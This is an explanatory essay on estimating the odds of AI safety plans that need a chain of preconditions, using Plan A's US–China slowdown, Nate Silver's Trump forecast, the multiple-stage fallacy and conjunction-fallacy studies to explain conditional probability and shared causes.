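# Judging AI strategies that depend on a long chain of preconditions

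## What does it mean for an AI strategy to depend on a chain of preconditions?

Some proposals for a safe transition to advanced AI work only if several things happen in order. Governments must want to act, then agree with one another, then find a way to check on one another, and researchers must solve a hard technical problem in the time this gives them. A detailed recent example is Plan A, which six authors published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It proposes that the United States and China slow AI development. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction, that "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn soon abandoned that view, but another reader, Tyler John, reported the same reaction.

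That remark contains two claims. The first is that the events are unlikely. The second, expressed by the words "have to", is that the plan needs every one of them. Much of the public argument has been about the first claim, and thezvi's list of ten common objections opens with the claims that America will never do it and that China will never do it. Whether the plan needs all the events matters just as much and is easier to get wrong.

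Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. They may get there suddenly, because AI systems can do some of the research that improves AI. The very rapid progress that could follow is called an intelligence explosion. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend, and most slowdown proposals stem from the fear that an intelligence explosion would leave alignment research far behind. To slow things down, governments would mainly have to control compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on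 rules", and rivals who distrust each other are unlikely to restrain themselves without it. A roadmap is a published proposal that sets out the steps from the present to a safe outcome with advanced AI.

A precondition is something that must hold before the next step of a plan can begin or can work. A step can sometimes begin without everything it needs to work. For example, two governments can sign a treaty when neither has any means of checking compliance, though verification may well be a precondition for the treaty doing any good.

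A conditional probability is the chance of a step succeeding, given that all earlier steps have succeeded. For two events A and B the definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

or, in words, the share of the cases with A that also have B. People mix this up with the plain chance of B all the time. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, cites two figures from the plan's own authors. Individually they give it a 3–15 percent chance of occurring, and their analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. The 48 percent applies only to worlds in which the agreement exists. Nobody should read it as a forecast about the world of 2026, where there is no agreement to collapse.

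### Chains, alternatives and mixtures

In a chain, success requires every step:

> political will → agreement → verification → safe outcome

The whole can never be likelier than its least likely step, however good the others look. With a set of alternatives, any one is enough:

> whistleblowers **or** network taps **or** security features in chips → verification

Here the set is at least as likely to work as its best method. How much the other methods add depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. For example, if three methods all need the same missing invention, having all three is no better than having one until somebody invents it.

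A mixture has steps that success requires, and more than one way of completing some of them:

> political will → agreement → (whistleblowers **or** network taps **or** security features in chips) → safe outcome

None of these diagrams shows what the early steps are worth on their own. An all-or-nothing plan yields nothing unless every step succeeds, but not every chain is all-or-nothing. For example, final success may require both a treaty and a technical breakthrough, but the treaty may still do some good if the breakthrough never comes.

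Real plans usually combine requirements that must all be met with alternative ways of meeting them. For example, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. Inspectors must confirm that the models a country declares, and their outputs, were produced as claimed, that those models have the properties the rules require, that all use of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. If a regime achieved only three of these, a determined country could still cheat. But Baker and colleagues also describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that record things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. On their analysis, a full implementation of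 any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

So "verification" in a list of steps stands for four requirements and six ways of meeting them. Treating it as one fragile invention would be too pessimistic, but not all six ways work today. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure progress substantially. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but it is unclear how well they would work.

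A written plan has to follow one path, which can hide the alternatives. Plan A includes "total research transparency", the publication of all AI research, and a reader of the scenario could easily take this for one more improbable thing that has to go right. In the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, one of the plan's defenders says that this part is not essential and that laxer proposals would also fit. The reply also accepts that Plan A will never happen exactly as written, and compares it in this respect to the plans for the Normandy invasion. That is a reasonable defence, because any detailed story has only a tiny chance of coming true in every detail, and the plan should not be judged by that chance. Still, Plan A makes the mistake easy, because a scenario does not make clear which of its details are essential, as the AI Futures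 Project admits in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*.

There is also more than one route to the agreement step. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of Plan A, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might sign out of self-interest, because it shares many of the American worries and, being behind in the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, relies more on pressure. He expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to secure a mutual deal. A government could try both approaches, so showing that one would fail does not show that there will be no agreement.

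A description can also leave out steps that a plan requires, which makes the plan look easier than it is. When the AI Futures Project drafted its plan, its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either country had an AI that could program better than any human. Only when they tried to write out what would happen next did they notice that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They then added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the plan, argues in *Plan A*, a post on further work, that rival plans are more likely to hide difficulties of this kind if nobody has gamed them out concretely even once. Larsen has an obvious interest in saying so, but the pause example is decent evidence for it.

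Writing a scenario does not expose every precondition, though. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post admired the detail but pointed out that the scenario requires American leaders to see AI and China as one problem by 2028, which they might well not do. Friedman makes a similar complaint more forcefully, arguing that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political transformation the policy depends on. Baker and colleagues mention that someone also has to work out which technical rules would reduce the danger, a requirement rarely listed as its own step. Even perfect verification shows only that everyone is obeying the rules, so two governments could verify compliance to a very high standard and still be following a useless rule.

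A rough check helps with both problems. The first step is to ask, for each item on the list, whether the plan could still reach its goal by some other route without it. If it could, the item is one alternative among several, and its low odds matter less than they seem to. The second step is to ask what each remaining item depends on that the list leaves out.

### A five-step example

An invented plan makes these ideas easier to handle. It has five steps, and each has a conditional probability.

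| Step | What counts as success | Chance, given that all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political will | Both governments want a slowdown enough to bear its costs | 0.5 |
| 2. International agreement | They conclude a deal with definite limits on AI development | 0.6 |
| 3. Working verification | Each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond | 0.7 |
| 4. Alignment research | Researchers succeed within the time the agreement gains | 0.6 |
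| 5. Safe move to more capable systems | Developers go beyond the old limits without losing control | 0.8 |

The numbers are invented and should not be quoted as estimates. Their purpose is to let readers do the arithmetic and see how the answer changes.

Each probability in the table after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.7 for verification, for example, means that verification would work in 70 of 100 worlds where political will has formed and the two governments have concluded their deal. The table doesn't give the chance that verification works without a deal, which might be much lower because no government would be paying for inspectors. The 0.7 also covers every route to the goal, so step 3 still succeeds if whistleblowers provide the verification after the network taps have failed. The 0.5 for political will is an ordinary probability because no step comes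 before it.

The table lists the steps in the order in which they have to succeed, which need not be the order in which people start work on them. Verification is third, but engineers who waited for the signatures would be starting late, as Plan A found with its pause. Alignment research is already going on without any agreement. Steps 1 and 2 also have some basis in current events. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concerns about catastrophic risks had by September put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. But an agenda item falls well short of political will as the table uses the term, and even further short of a treaty.

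### Why one number is not enough

The table contains the information needed to work out how likely the five-step plan is to succeed completely. But that probability doesn't show how good success would be, or what would happen in all the other cases.

An outcome's score measures how much better or worse it is than the baseline, which is what would have happened if nobody had attempted the plan. In the example, the baseline scores 0 and full success scores 100. If the world was already heading for disaster, that disaster scores 0, and a plan that ends in the same disaster has made things no worse.

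People who disagree about a plan often disagree about the baseline, meaning what would happen without it. The writer Ramez Naam attacked Plan A as a recipe for authoritarianism. thezvi replied that Naam seemed to be comparing it with a world in which AI races ahead without major restrictions and nothing goes seriously wrong. Plan A has a very different baseline, since an earlier scenario from the same team predicted that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. If that prediction is right, even a clumsy slowdown could be a large gain, but measured against Naam's baseline, the plan could be a loss even if every step succeeded. Naam's reason for choosing that baseline is that diminishing returns in AI research make a runaway improbable. Estimating the odds of a treaty more carefully won't settle this dispute, because it is about where AI is going.

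Partial value is the gain or loss, against the baseline, when a plan stops after some steps but before the last. Suppose the example gets through verification and then the alignment research fails. The world might have gained some years and a habit of mutual inspection. Or it might have gained a stock of chips, ready for a faster race once the deal breaks down, a danger that Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", as thezvi reports. The 0.6 in the table is the same in either case. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, says that it is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". This claim is about the plan's value, and Greenblatt agrees that the plan is unlikely to happen.

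A fallback is a different course of action to switch to when a step fails. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but sees some chance that attempting it would produce evidence to convince world leaders to switch to Plan S, a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. On that view, much of Plan A's value lies in the chance of switching to Plan S. But the switch has its own preconditions. Leaders would have to heed the warning signs, which Soares thinks would take unusual competence and luck.

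Finally, comparing a plan with the baseline shows whether attempting it beats not attempting it, but another plan might do better still. One condition is easy to overlook because it never appears in the chain. thezvi agrees with a critic that Plan A is justified only if alignment is hard enough that the world needs the plan, but tractable enough for the work to finish before the deal unravels. If alignment turned out to be easy, step 4 would succeed, but a less demanding plan might have done just as well.

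The AI Futures Project asks critics to judge Plan A against the best existing plans and not against a "hazy but pleasant fantasy". The request is fair if the rival plans get the same scrutiny. Racing ahead needs no treaty or inspectors, but it does need someone to work out how to control superintelligent AI during the race, with competitors close behind. That is a precondition even if supporters of racing haven't listed it.

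## How should the chance that every step succeeds be worked out?

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). A third step adds a third factor, which gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The same pattern applies to a plan with any number of steps. For the five-step example, it helps to picture 1,000 worlds in which somebody attempts the plan.

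| Step | Chance, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Worlds still on track |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political will | 0.5 | 500 |
| 2. International agreement | 0.6 | 300 |
| 3. Working verification | 0.7 | 210 |
| 4. Alignment research | 0.6 | 126 |
| 5. Safe move to more capable systems | 0.8 | about 101 |

Complete success happens in about 10 percent of the worlds, even though no step has worse than even odds.

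Multiplying like this does not assume that the steps are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to an AI catastrophe, makes the same point about its own formula, which combines the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe with the chance that a permanent, existential outcome follows. The assumption enters when people instead multiply the chance of each step regardless of whether the earlier ones succeed, such as the overall chance of a treaty and the overall chance of working verification. That product is reliable only if success at one step makes no difference to the next, which is rare in politics.

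The chance that AI turns out well can be higher than 10 percent, because it could also turn out well if the plan fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits the total risk into a part that runs through the catastrophe and a part that doesn't, and warns against dropping the second part without explicitly assuming that it is zero. The same warning applies to good outcomes. If a third of the worlds where the five-step plan fails end safely for some other reason, the total chance of a safe outcome is about 40 percent.

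### When steps share a cause

Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile. Each of five steps has a 0.9 chance of success in a cooperative world and a 0.3 chance in a hostile one, and within either kind of world the steps are independent. Each step then has an average chance of 0.6, so someone who treats the five as independent will calculate the chance that all of them succeed as 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent.

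The right method is to multiply the chances of the steps within each kind of world, then average the results. Five steps at 0.9 give 59 percent, and five at 0.3 give about 0.2 percent. If the two kinds of world are equally likely, the average is about 30 percent, nearly four times the 8 percent that comes from averaging the chances to 0.6 before multiplying.

The gap arises because each success is evidence about what kind of world it is. Hostile worlds mostly drop out at the first or second step, so anyone who gets as far as the fourth is almost certainly in a cooperative one:

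| Step | Chance, before the step, that the world is cooperative | Chance of the step, given earlier successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 30 percent, as the chain rule requires. An estimator who wrote 0.6 in every row would be right about the first step but increasingly wrong about the later ones.

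In a real AI plan, the shared cause might be a public scare or a pair of leaders who trust each other. Governments that want a slowdown badly enough to sign a treaty are also more likely to pay for inspectors. But goodwill doesn't help every step equally. It can give alignment research more time without making the scientific problem any easier, which is one reason the chance in the five-step example falls back to 0.6 at that step.

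A shared cause can also matter within a single step. The last step of the example needs every developer to go past the old limits without losing control. If there are ten developers, and each independently has a 98 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 82 percent. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that more developers mean more chances for somebody to be careless, but also that they all face the same difficulty of alignment. If the available methods either work for everyone or fail for everyone, ten developers are hardly riskier than one, and the step's chance of success is close to 98 percent.

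### When one step makes another harder

Conditions that help one step can also hurt another, and then multiplying the steps' overall chances gives too high a figure. Suppose a strategy needs both political will and successful alignment research, and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress frightens governments, so political will has a chance of 0.9, but it leaves researchers little time, so alignment has a chance of only 0.3. With slow progress, the two chances are swapped. Each step averages 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 36 percent. The true figure is 27 percent, because the chance of both succeeding is 0.9 × 0.3 whether progress is fast or slow. Once political will has formed, the chance that the research succeeds is 45 percent rather than 60, because political will is more likely to form when progress is fast and researchers have little time.

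In a well-known forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten required steps, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a severe depression, gave them conditional chances between 16 and 95 percent, and multiplied these to get 0.4 percent. They expected that in a world on the way to such AI, companies would build chip factories and power plants far faster than they otherwise would, which raises the chance of one step. They also expected more regulation and more war in that world, as governments reacted to threatened jobs and rival countries feared for their markets and armies, which lowers the chance of other steps.

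An AI treaty could easily have the second problem. Terms that persuade one government to negotiate may put the other off, and a first success may alert opponents who had not been paying attention.

Knowing only the chance of each step on its own leaves a wide range of possible answers. Two steps at 0.6 each might both succeed as rarely as 20 percent of the time or as often as 60 percent, depending on how their successes overlap. For five steps at 0.6, the range runs from zero to 60 percent. Refining the individual chances won't narrow the range much, so it is necessary to consider how the steps affect one another.

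### Nate Silver's six stages

The best-known example of a chain that went wrong is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", on Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives about 1.6 percent, and the published forecast was 2 percent.

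By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. The Associated Press count in The Texas Tribune (2016) gave him 738 delegates, against 463 for Ted Cruz and 143 for John Kasich, with 1,237 needed to win. According to 270toWin's *Cruz, Trump Split As Sanders Takes 2 of 3 From Clinton* (2016), Trump needed about 53 percent of the remaining delegates. Two of Silver's stages were left, and multiplying a 50 percent chance for each gives 25 percent. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put Trump's chance at 74 percent when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky critiqued Silver's forecast that spring.

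Trump's chance of winning the nomination fell from 67 to 44 percent on the betting site PredictIt in the week to 1 April, according to the Reuters report *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016). HuffPost described a similar fall on another index, which had been in the 70s until that week. So Yudkowsky's comparison used a figure from near Trump's high point. But even 44 percent is well above 25 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

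One surprise does not prove that a 2 percent forecast was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance do happen. Yudkowsky and Arbital both accept that a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. They object to the 25 percent, because someone who had just watched Trump win state after state should not have given the remaining stages the same odds as before.

Silver's own explanations have less to do with multiplication. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that the early percentages were subjective odds, not the output of a statistical model, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data. A decade later, in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver called the episode "the biggest mistake of my career" and blamed it on a story drawn from the 2012 race, in which insurgent candidates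 surged and then faded, and on academic research suggesting that party elites usually get their way.

Those explanations point to a shared cause. The belief that the party establishment would stop Trump bears on all six stages, and if it was false, all six were easier than they looked. As an invented example, suppose the belief was equally likely to be right or wrong, and the chance of passing each stage was 0.2 if it was right and 0.8 if it was wrong. The average chance per stage is still 0.5, but the chance of passing all six is now 13 percent. A candidate who has already passed four has a 64 percent chance of passing the last two.

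This reconstruction deserves some suspicion because it was made in hindsight. When Silver suggested in 2016 that 10 to 12 percent would have been a sensible starting point, the polling analyst Wang (2016) objected in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the revised number only looked rigorous, and doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost. Wang thought the polls had long pointed to Trump. Better arithmetic would have helped Silver, but so would giving more weight to the evidence he had.

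### Is it a fallacy?

Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy after this case. People commit it when they split an outcome into many stages, give each stage too low a chance, and multiply the chances until the outcome looks absurdly unlikely. Yudkowsky attributes it to three mistakes.

When people estimate the chance of a later step, they don't adjust enough for the success of the earlier ones. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver judged the delegate race by imagining Trump as he was in August 2015. Silver should have imagined a candidate who had already succeeded at four earlier stages. Knowing the chain rule doesn't prevent this mistake, because imagining a success changes people's minds much less than seeing one.

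People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. To reach the market's 74 percent, Silver would have needed something like 90 percent for one remaining stage and 80 percent for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that this would have sounded overconfident. Readers who have learned to distrust confident predictions are especially prone to this mistake. If an outcome has an even chance and somebody splits it into ten equal steps, each step needs a probability of about 93 percent. An estimator who is reluctant to go above 80 percent for any step will get at most about 11 percent for the whole, and a critic who wants a still lower number can list more steps.

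Finally, people leave out alternative routes. Yudkowsky thought this had played no critical part in Silver's forecast, but it probably mattered a little, because Silver's last two stages were partly substitutes for each other. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. On 1 April, the PredictIt prices that Athavaley reported also implied a 69 percent chance of a brokered convention, one with no outright winner beforehand. That left only 31 percent for everything else, so at least 13 points of Trump's 44 percent must have come from winning such a convention.

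Critics of the "fallacy" label have a fair point that the equation itself is a theorem. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the name leaves it unclear whether the fallacy is splitting an event into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. The post had called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, a "ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied that all the probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes on purpose because one was much likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases where people had used the method, and whether it had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy.

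Another commenter gave the best defence of Yudkowsky's side. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make somebody likelier to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to account for how each success affected about 30 separate probabilities, which hardly anyone could do well.

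There is surprisingly little evidence on which side is right about accuracy. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the method gives systematically low answers, though its author was only 75 percent confident of being largely correct. But a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is one person's memory, but it is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. If an estimator refuses to split a plan into steps, the plan still needs every step to succeed, and the estimator has no written record of them.

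Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They ask whether they have ignored parallel paths or failed to condition properly, and conclude that they have done neither. They may be right, but writers who haven't conditioned far enough usually think they have, so it is hard to settle such a dispute by checking one's own reasoning.

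### Long lists of alternatives

Listing alternatives can inflate a probability, just as listing requirements can deflate it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short guide to the terms, calls a model disjunctive if any one of several conditions would be enough for the outcome to happen. Each condition added to such a list can only raise the combined chance.

If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification has a 30 percent chance of working (an invented figure), and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one works is 88 percent. If there is instead a 50 percent chance that governments tolerate intrusive inspection, and each layer has a 50 percent chance of working if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't, the average for each layer is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one works falls to 73 percent. If all six layers need the same concession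 from the same government, and would all work once they had it, the chance is 30 percent.

Shared causes therefore make a chain of requirements more likely to hold than you would estimate by multiplying the individual probabilities, but they also make a set of alternatives more likely to all fail together.

Reluctance to assign very low probabilities also causes errors here. An advocate might list ten unlikely ways a plan could be rescued and give each 5 percent, because 1 percent sounds dismissive. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40 percent at 5 percent each, but only about 10 percent at 1 percent each.

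### From forecasts of disaster to plans

Most of this argument has been about whether AI will destroy humanity. In a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Nobody might ever build superintelligent agents (10 percent), ordinary training might make them safe (70 percent), better alignment methods might do so (70 percent), people might shut AI down after a near miss (60 percent), or such an AI might be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent). Together, these estimates give a 2.6 percent chance that all five fail.

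Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Soares's institute, argued that this estimate was an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection and answered that the figures were explicitly conditional. Harms replied that saying so is not enough, and objected in particular to falling back on general uncertainty at each step. Harms imagined someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99 sounds reasonable for a year nobody knows anything about. Over the century, that implies a 63 percent chance of extinction. Careless splitting can therefore produce a high estimate of risk as easily as a low one, depending on which outcome someone chooses to split.

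Harms shares the book's pessimism and isn't neutral, but one of the figures does look suspicious. Bentham's Bulldog gave better alignment methods a 70 percent chance of working, the same as ordinary training. The estimate for better methods, though, applies only if ordinary training has already failed, in which case alignment is probably a hard problem. Lowering that estimate to 40 percent doubles the risk, to about 5 percent.

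The example can also be read as a plan for avoiding disaster, which succeeds if any one of the five barriers holds. The estimate of 2.6 percent for disaster is also an estimate of 97.4 percent for avoiding it, so if the first is too low, the second is too high. Conversely, anyone who argues that disaster could come from any of a dozen directions is also arguing that safety depends on a long chain of preconditions, because a dozen things must all go right.

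This matters for plans because people tend to notice the fallacy only when they dislike the answer. Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A, that too many unlikely things had to go right, has the same form as the argument that AI doom needs too many unlikely things to go wrong. Both could be sound. A reader who dismisses one for its form should be ready to dismiss the other, but it is better to check the numbers in each. Underestimating the chance of a disaster makes people complacent, and underestimating the chance of a safe outcome may lead them to give up on a plan that had a fair chance of working.

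Plans also differ from forecasts in ways that affect the calculation. People work to make each step happen, and their opponents work to stop them. An early success can bring money and staff to the next step. A planner who fails at a step can sometimes try again, but the five-step example counts all attempts at a step as one success or failure.

### Estimating a chain

The following procedure guards against both kinds of error, though it can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

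1. **Define the goal, then cut the list.** Keep only true requirements, with alternatives grouped into one step, and merge steps that would almost always succeed or fail together. Any order is mathematically valid, so choose the one that makes the conditional chances easiest to judge.

2. **Describe the world before giving the number.** For the verification step, write a few sentences about how the two governments came to sign, what frightened or tempted them, and who is in charge by then. Estimate the chance for that world. If the number would have been the same without the description, the conditioning has probably not gone far enough.

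3. **Name the shared causes.** If one unknown fact affects several steps, such as how hard alignment is, work out the whole chain once for each possibility and average the final answers. Averaging each step first is the mistake that turned 30 percent into 8.

4. **Look for successes that cause trouble later.** Ask what made each step succeed, and whether the same thing would make a later step harder.

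5. **Allow extreme numbers where there are reasons for them.** Imagine 100 worlds that have reached a given step and try to say how it fails in some of them. Someone who can fill only three of those worlds with believable failures should write 97 percent. The same discipline applies to unlikely alternatives, which may deserve 1 percent or less.

6. **Try to break all the alternatives at once.** For any step with several routes, look for a single event that would close them all. If there is one, the chance of the step can't be higher than the chance that the event doesn't happen.

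7. **Test the chain from the middle.** This is the check that Silver's forecast failed. In the five-step example, the last two steps together have a chance of 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. Somebody who would be much more hopeful than that on seeing a signed treaty and working inspections should raise the later numbers now, and somebody who would be less hopeful should lower them.

8. **Estimate the whole in another way and compare.** Use two or three broad steps, or judge the outcome directly. If the answers are far apart, find the number responsible before trusting either of them.

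9. **Report a range.** Raising every probability in the five-step example by 0.1 takes the answer from 10 percent to 21, and lowering every one by 0.1 takes it to 4. Few people could defend their estimates of a future treaty to within 0.1, so a claim that the plan has "a 10 percent chance" is more precise than anyone's knowledge of it.

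## Do people overrate plans with many steps?

Most people who read about a plan don't multiply anything. They form an impression of the whole, and psychologists have tested such impressions since the early 1970s. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three kinds of bet:

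| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50 percent red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red | 52% |

Most people preferred the bet on seven red marbles in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red marble in seven. Both times they picked the bet less likely to pay. The chances differed by only two percentage points in each choice, so the mistake would have cost them little, but people choosing at random would have split evenly.

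Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, which means starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. In another experiment, people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. With the marbles, people start from 90 percent for seven draws in a row and stop adjusting too early, because the right answer is far lower. For at least one red marble they start from 10 percent, so their estimate ends up too low.

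Tversky and Kahneman applied this to planning. People overrate a new product's chances because it succeeds only if a series of events all happen. They also underrate the risk that a nuclear reactor will malfunction, since the failure of any essential part is enough to cause it. In the five-step example, no step has a probability below 0.5, so a reader who anchors on the individual steps could easily estimate an overall probability well above the true 10 percent.

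The order of the steps may matter too. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably had time for only the first few multiplications and extrapolated from there. If people do something similar with plans, a plan that opens with its easiest steps will look better than the same plan with its hardest steps first.

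### Why detail makes a plan more convincing

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a study closer to real forecasting, because its events, unlike marble draws, had no stated odds. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme answers, were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

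An invasion and a suspension together can't be likelier than a suspension alone, because every case with both includes a suspension. Judging two events together to be likelier than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made the same mistake with oil, giving a 0.22 percent chance to a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption and a 0.36 percent chance to that drop along with a dramatic rise in prices.

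A break in relations is hard to picture without a reason, and the invasion supplies one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely the two are together. Suppose an invasion has a 2 percent chance and would lead to a break 20 percent of the time, so the chance of both is 0.4 percent. Someone who thinks mainly about how the Americans would react to an invasion starts from 20 percent and, even after adjusting down, may still end up far above 0.4 percent.

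Another of their experiments isolated the effect of a causal link. They asked 115 students which was more probable: that Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that Mr F. had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the longer statement. When the researchers made the person over 55 an unrelated Mr G., that share fell to 29 percent, even though the separate facts were exactly as likely as before. So a large part of the error came from age seeming to explain the heart attack.

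An AI roadmap has many links of this kind. For example, a public scare gets leaders to negotiate, they agree on a treaty, and the treaty funds inspectors. Each added link makes the story more coherent but can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

People often read too much into the Istanbul result. No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but we can't tell from the experiment which was further off. Those who read only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland, so their 0.14 percent may have been the worse estimate. Describing a route to an outcome can correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had thought of the route.

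Stronger evidence comes from people who saw both statements. In the best-known case, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. More than 85 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The basic effect has recurred, including in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset with answers from over 2,000 people. There, each person rated only one version, on a scale from 1 to 6. The feminist bank teller averaged 3.38 and the plain bank teller 2.43, and the gap was almost the same in a second wave.

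The way a question is asked strongly affects how many people make the error. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, report from earlier research that 70 percent of people made it when they rated such statements from 0 to 100, but only 22 percent did when they had to say how many of 100 people would fit each description. This gives some support to picturing a plan as 1,000 worlds and counting the ones where it is still on track. In their own experiments, thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characters, but not about drawing poker chips with known odds. Talking through a plan may therefore help people judge its story without correcting their arithmetic.

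Asking an AI system doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested the model Jev on a conjunction problem, 500 times with the original wording and 500 times with an edited version. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version incorrectly every time. The original wording is famous and may have been in Jev's training data.

### A rival explanation: random noise

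People might make these errors without being drawn to stories at all. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, assume that people estimate a probability sensibly, by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but sometimes misread a case. If the true probability is p and the chance of misreading is d, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × p + d

With the noise level d at 0.05, people estimate a true 90 percent chance as 86 percent on average, and a true 10 percent chance as 14 percent. Noise pushes estimates of likely events down and estimates of unlikely events up, leaving only 50 percent unchanged. Costello and Watts add that combined events are harder to classify, so the noise is greater. They fitted their model to two experiments in which people estimated how many of 20 coloured shapes were, for example, red squares. The fitted value of d was 0.05 for single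 features and 0.09 for combinations.

The model explains why the rate of conjunction errors ranges from about 10 percent for some pairs of events to 85 percent for others. It also fits experiments that are hard to explain with Tversky and Kahneman's account. In one, about the hair colour and number of eyes of aliens on imaginary planets, people had no stereotype to go on but made as many errors as with Linda. The fit isn't perfect, though. When the true share of a combination was 40 percent, people said about 50, and the model predicts 42.

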